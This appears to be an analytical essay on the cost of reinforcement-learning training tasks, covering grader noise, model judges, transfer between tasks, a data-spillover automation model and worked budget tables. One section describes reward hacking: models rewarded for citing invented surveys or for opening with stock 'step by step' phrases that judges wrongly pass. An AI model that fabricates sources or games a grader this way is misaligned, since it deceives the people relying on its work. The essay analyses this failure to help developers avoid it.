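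Their equations describe the average course of training and leave out random variation in which attempts the model makes. In that idealised case, a grader with $a = b = 0.1$ slows training by a factor of only 1.25 when half the attempts succeed. The factor is 1.56 when that variation is the main limit, so the true slowdown may well be between the two.

One method in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* corrects for known error rates by subtracting $a$ from each reward and dividing the result by $1-a-b$. This restores the right average reward but also multiplies the random variation by $1/(1-a-b)$, so the correction alone doesn't reduce the number of attempts required.

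### Errors that more attempts can't cure

All of this assumes that every bad output is equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that a judge passes 90 per cent of good budget memos and 10 per cent of bad ones, but passes 95 per cent of the rare memos that cite an invented survey of residents. Overall, $J$ is 0.8. But if we compare good memos only with those that cite an invented survey, $J$ is $0.90 - 0.95 = -0.05$, so inventing a survey earns slightly more reward on average than doing good work. Extra attempts make the model more likely to try inventing a survey and be rewarded for it.

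A model can open any answer with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* cites tests in which model judges passed between 35 and 66.8 per cent of bad answers that began this way.

The developer has to fix the rubric, change the judge or find another grader. More environments wouldn't help, since the same judge would make the same mistakes in each one. The third claim is therefore only partly right, because more practice compensates for random grading errors but makes systematic ones more harmful.

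### One judge for many occupations

Model judges could also make a low share of automatically checkable tasks less of a problem. Programmers often have to write a separate check for each task, while one model can judge memos, lesson plans and legal briefs. Once a developer has a good judge, adding another occupation requires no new grading software.

The rubrics are harder to share. A rubric for a budget memo is little use for a lesson plan, and even two budget memos may need different criteria if the towns have different problems. Developers can have language models write rubrics, and Gunjal and colleagues found that these worked about as well as physicians' rubrics when the model had reference answers. But Kourabi and Patel report that people still wrote most rubrics in early 2026.

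Program checks aren't always written one at a time either. In *Echoverse*, a database query produces the correct result for each task, such as a booking with particular dates or an account balance. The same language model then compares that result with what the agent reported or changed in the database, using one method for the booking site, the code-hosting site and the bank. The model isn't given the agent's actions or explanations, and it judges only whether the two results match, for example whether $288 is close enough to $287.62.

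This grader still uses a model, but its job is much closer to checking against a reference answer than to judging a memo. Like a judge, it can be reused across many tasks. The remaining work for both kinds of task is deciding what a good result would be in each case.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, describe a choice between a few carefully made tasks and many generated ones with weaker rewards. They prefer the expensive tasks and had a commercial interest in them, since their company, Mechanize, was selling training environments, but the cost of compute partly supports their view. Barber and Denain report Mechanize's estimate that training uses around $2,400 of computation per task. At that price, saving $500 on a grader isn't worthwhile if the grader then spoils the training.

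### Does checkable practice improve judged work?

If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, developers can cover the economy with fewer judged tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on 5,000 prompts each. They kept the training algorithm the same and varied the prompts and the reward, which came either from a program that compared the final answer with a reference answer or from an existing reward model trained on human preferences.

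| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics prompts, program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics and half chat prompts, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

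Training on checkable mathematics produced 45 per cent of the improvement that chat training achieved on AlpacaEval 2 and 71 per cent on Arena-Hard, two chat tests scored by a judge. But adding more checkable training doesn't seem to close the gap with chat training. An existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two tests, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

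Chat training also carried over to mathematics and code, where it scored almost as high as mathematics training. The exception was the hardest competition problems, on which mathematics training scored slightly higher (14.3 against 11.7 per cent). Practice on uncheckable work such as chat can therefore replace some of the checkable practice, which counts against the view that uncheckable work is a burden on training.

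The results of Yin, Fu and colleagues suggest that a smaller share of checkable tasks could require more training tasks overall. Chat scores kept improving as they added chat prompts, while most of the gains in mathematics and code came within the first 1,000 prompts. However, the additional chat prompts needed no environments.

These percentages are not reliable estimates for office work. The model started with almost no ability to hold a conversation, so some of the improvement from mathematics may have come from simply learning to give complete answers. Another language model graded the chat tests, and it may share biases with the reward model used in training, although the gap remained when Arena-Hard's scoring adjusted for length and formatting (77.0 for chat training and 62.8 for mathematics). The models were also small, and writing a chat reply is very different from preparing a budget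 memo with a spreadsheet attached.

People in the industry also seem to expect partial transfer. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a head of product at Scale AI who sees proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well as others. Both the founder and Scale AI sell training material and would lose business if a small set of tasks were enough. The second claim is probably right that practice on checkable tasks can't replace practice on judged tasks, but wrong if it means that practice on checkable tasks hardly helps.

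### A model of spillovers between tasks

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, analyse what partial transfer could do across a whole economy. In their model, people or machines can produce each task $i$, and the quantity is

$$y_i = \psi^L\, l + \psi_i^K\big(\mathcal{A}_i(D)\big)\, k$$

where $l$ is labour, $k$ is capital such as AI systems, and $\psi^L$ and $\psi_i^K$ are how productive each one is. $D$ is the stock of data from every task, and $\mathcal{A}_i(D)$ is how much of it is effectively useful for task $i$. Firms automate a task when machines can do it more cheaply than people. Doing the task produces more data, which makes machines better at it and at any task that benefits from its data.

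Without such spillovers, complete automation depends on $\sigma$, which measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, and $\eta$, which governs how much additional data improves machines. If $\sigma \le 1/\eta$, machines eventually take over every task. If $\sigma$ is larger, capital may concentrate on the tasks that already have plenty of data, and people keep the rest.

Spillovers remove this condition. Farboodi and colleagues call an economy connected if a chain of tasks leads from any task to any other, with data from each task helping with the next. For example, bookkeeping data might help with auditing, and auditing data with financial advice, even if bookkeeping data doesn't help with financial advice directly. In a connected economy, machines eventually take over all tasks whatever the values of $\sigma$ and $\eta$.

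Automating the remaining tasks could take a very long time. In one version of the model, a core of closely related tasks automates quickly while weak links delay the rest. Stronger links within the core can prolong the delay by making it more profitable to invest capital there. Unless the stock of capital also grows, the share of tasks that people do falls only as a power of time. If that share fell in proportion to $1/t$, going from 10 to 5 per cent would take as long as it had taken to reach 10 per cent.

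Checkable tasks might form the core and judged tasks the rest, but that is an application of the model, not part of it. Farboodi and colleagues don't model graders or measure how strong the links between real tasks are, and their data comes from ordinary economic activity, not from environments that a developer buys. Still, the model suggests that the number of purpose-built judged tasks needed depends on the deadline. A developer who can wait for skills and data to spread needs fewer than one who wants an AI model to give financial advice next year.

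### A budget for 100,000 training tasks

A worked example shows how much the checkable share might matter. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 training tasks and compares a checkable share of 25 per cent with one of 50 per cent. Every value below is an assumption, chosen to fit the published ranges where there are any:

| Assumption | Value | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per environment | 250 for both kinds of task | Barber and Denain report hundreds |
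| Price of an environment | $100,000 | Between the $20,000 and $300,000 in the interviews |
| Price of a task and its grader | $1,000 for both kinds | Within the range of $200 to $2,000 |
| Attempts at a checkable task | 1,000 at $1 each | The top of a rough estimate that jsd, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes with approval |
| Errors in program checks | None | A simplification that favours checkable tasks |
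| Errors by the model judge | $a = b = 0.1$, all random, with about half of attempts successful | The worked example of grader noise |
| Price of judging one attempt | $0.40 | Close to the cheapest option in Dücker and colleagues' banking tests |

The judged tasks therefore need 1,562.5 attempts each on average, and the judge has to grade all of them. The totals, in millions of dollars, are:

| Cost | 25% checkable | 50% checkable |
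|---|---|---|
| 400 environments | 40 | 40 |
| 100,000 tasks with graders | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts | 142 | 128 |
| Model judge | 47 | 31 |
| **Total** | **329** | **299** |

Halving the checkable share raises the total by about 10 per cent and doesn't change the number of environments. The second result follows directly from assuming that both kinds of task fit 250 to an environment, and other assumptions change it:

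| What the judged tasks need | Environments at 25% checkable | Environments at 50% checkable |
|---|---|---|
| One environment per 250 tasks | 400 | 400 |
| One environment per 125 tasks | 700 | 600 |
| No environment, because the model only writes text | 100 | 200 |

A lower share of checkable tasks raises the number of environments needed by a sixth if judged tasks need twice as many as checkable ones, and halves it if judged tasks need none. Real judged work is a mixture of these cases, and nobody seems to have published the proportions.

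The next table changes one assumption at a time to show which has the most effect on the total cost. The computation row runs from the bottom of the range jsd quotes (100 attempts at $0.10 each) to Mechanize's estimate of $2,400, treated here as 1,000 attempts at $2.40 each. Totals are in millions of dollars.

| Assumption changed | Range | Total at 25% checkable | Total at 50% checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
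| Tasks per environment | 500 to 100 | 309 to 389 | 279 to 359 |
| Price of an environment | $20,000 to $300,000 | 297 to 409 | 267 to 379 |
| Each of the judge's error rates | 5% to 20% | 295 to 457 | 276 to 384 |
| Price of a task and its grader | $200 to $2,000 | 249 to 429 | 219 to 399 |
| Computation per checkable task | $10 to $2,400 | 146 to 528 | 144 to 479 |

The cost of computation affects the total most. At the low end of its range, the totals for the two shares differ by less than $2 million, because extra attempts add little to the total. At the high end, they differ by about $49 million.

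Fixing the number of tasks at 100,000 also leaves out transfer between tasks. With 25 per cent of tasks checkable, if practice on those let the developer drop half of the judged tasks, the total cost would fall from $329 million to about $195 million. This would save more than four times as much as raising the checkable share to 50 per cent.

The budget is most sensitive to the assumption that about half of the attempts succeed. If the model succeeded at judged tasks only 2 per cent of the time throughout training, it would need 8.2 times as many attempts as with a perfect grader, and the totals would be about $1,023 million and $762 million. This is an extreme case, since success rates should rise as the model learns. If it did happen, cutting the judge's error rates from 10 to 5 per cent would save about $440 million at the lower share, roughly eleven times the cost of all the environments.
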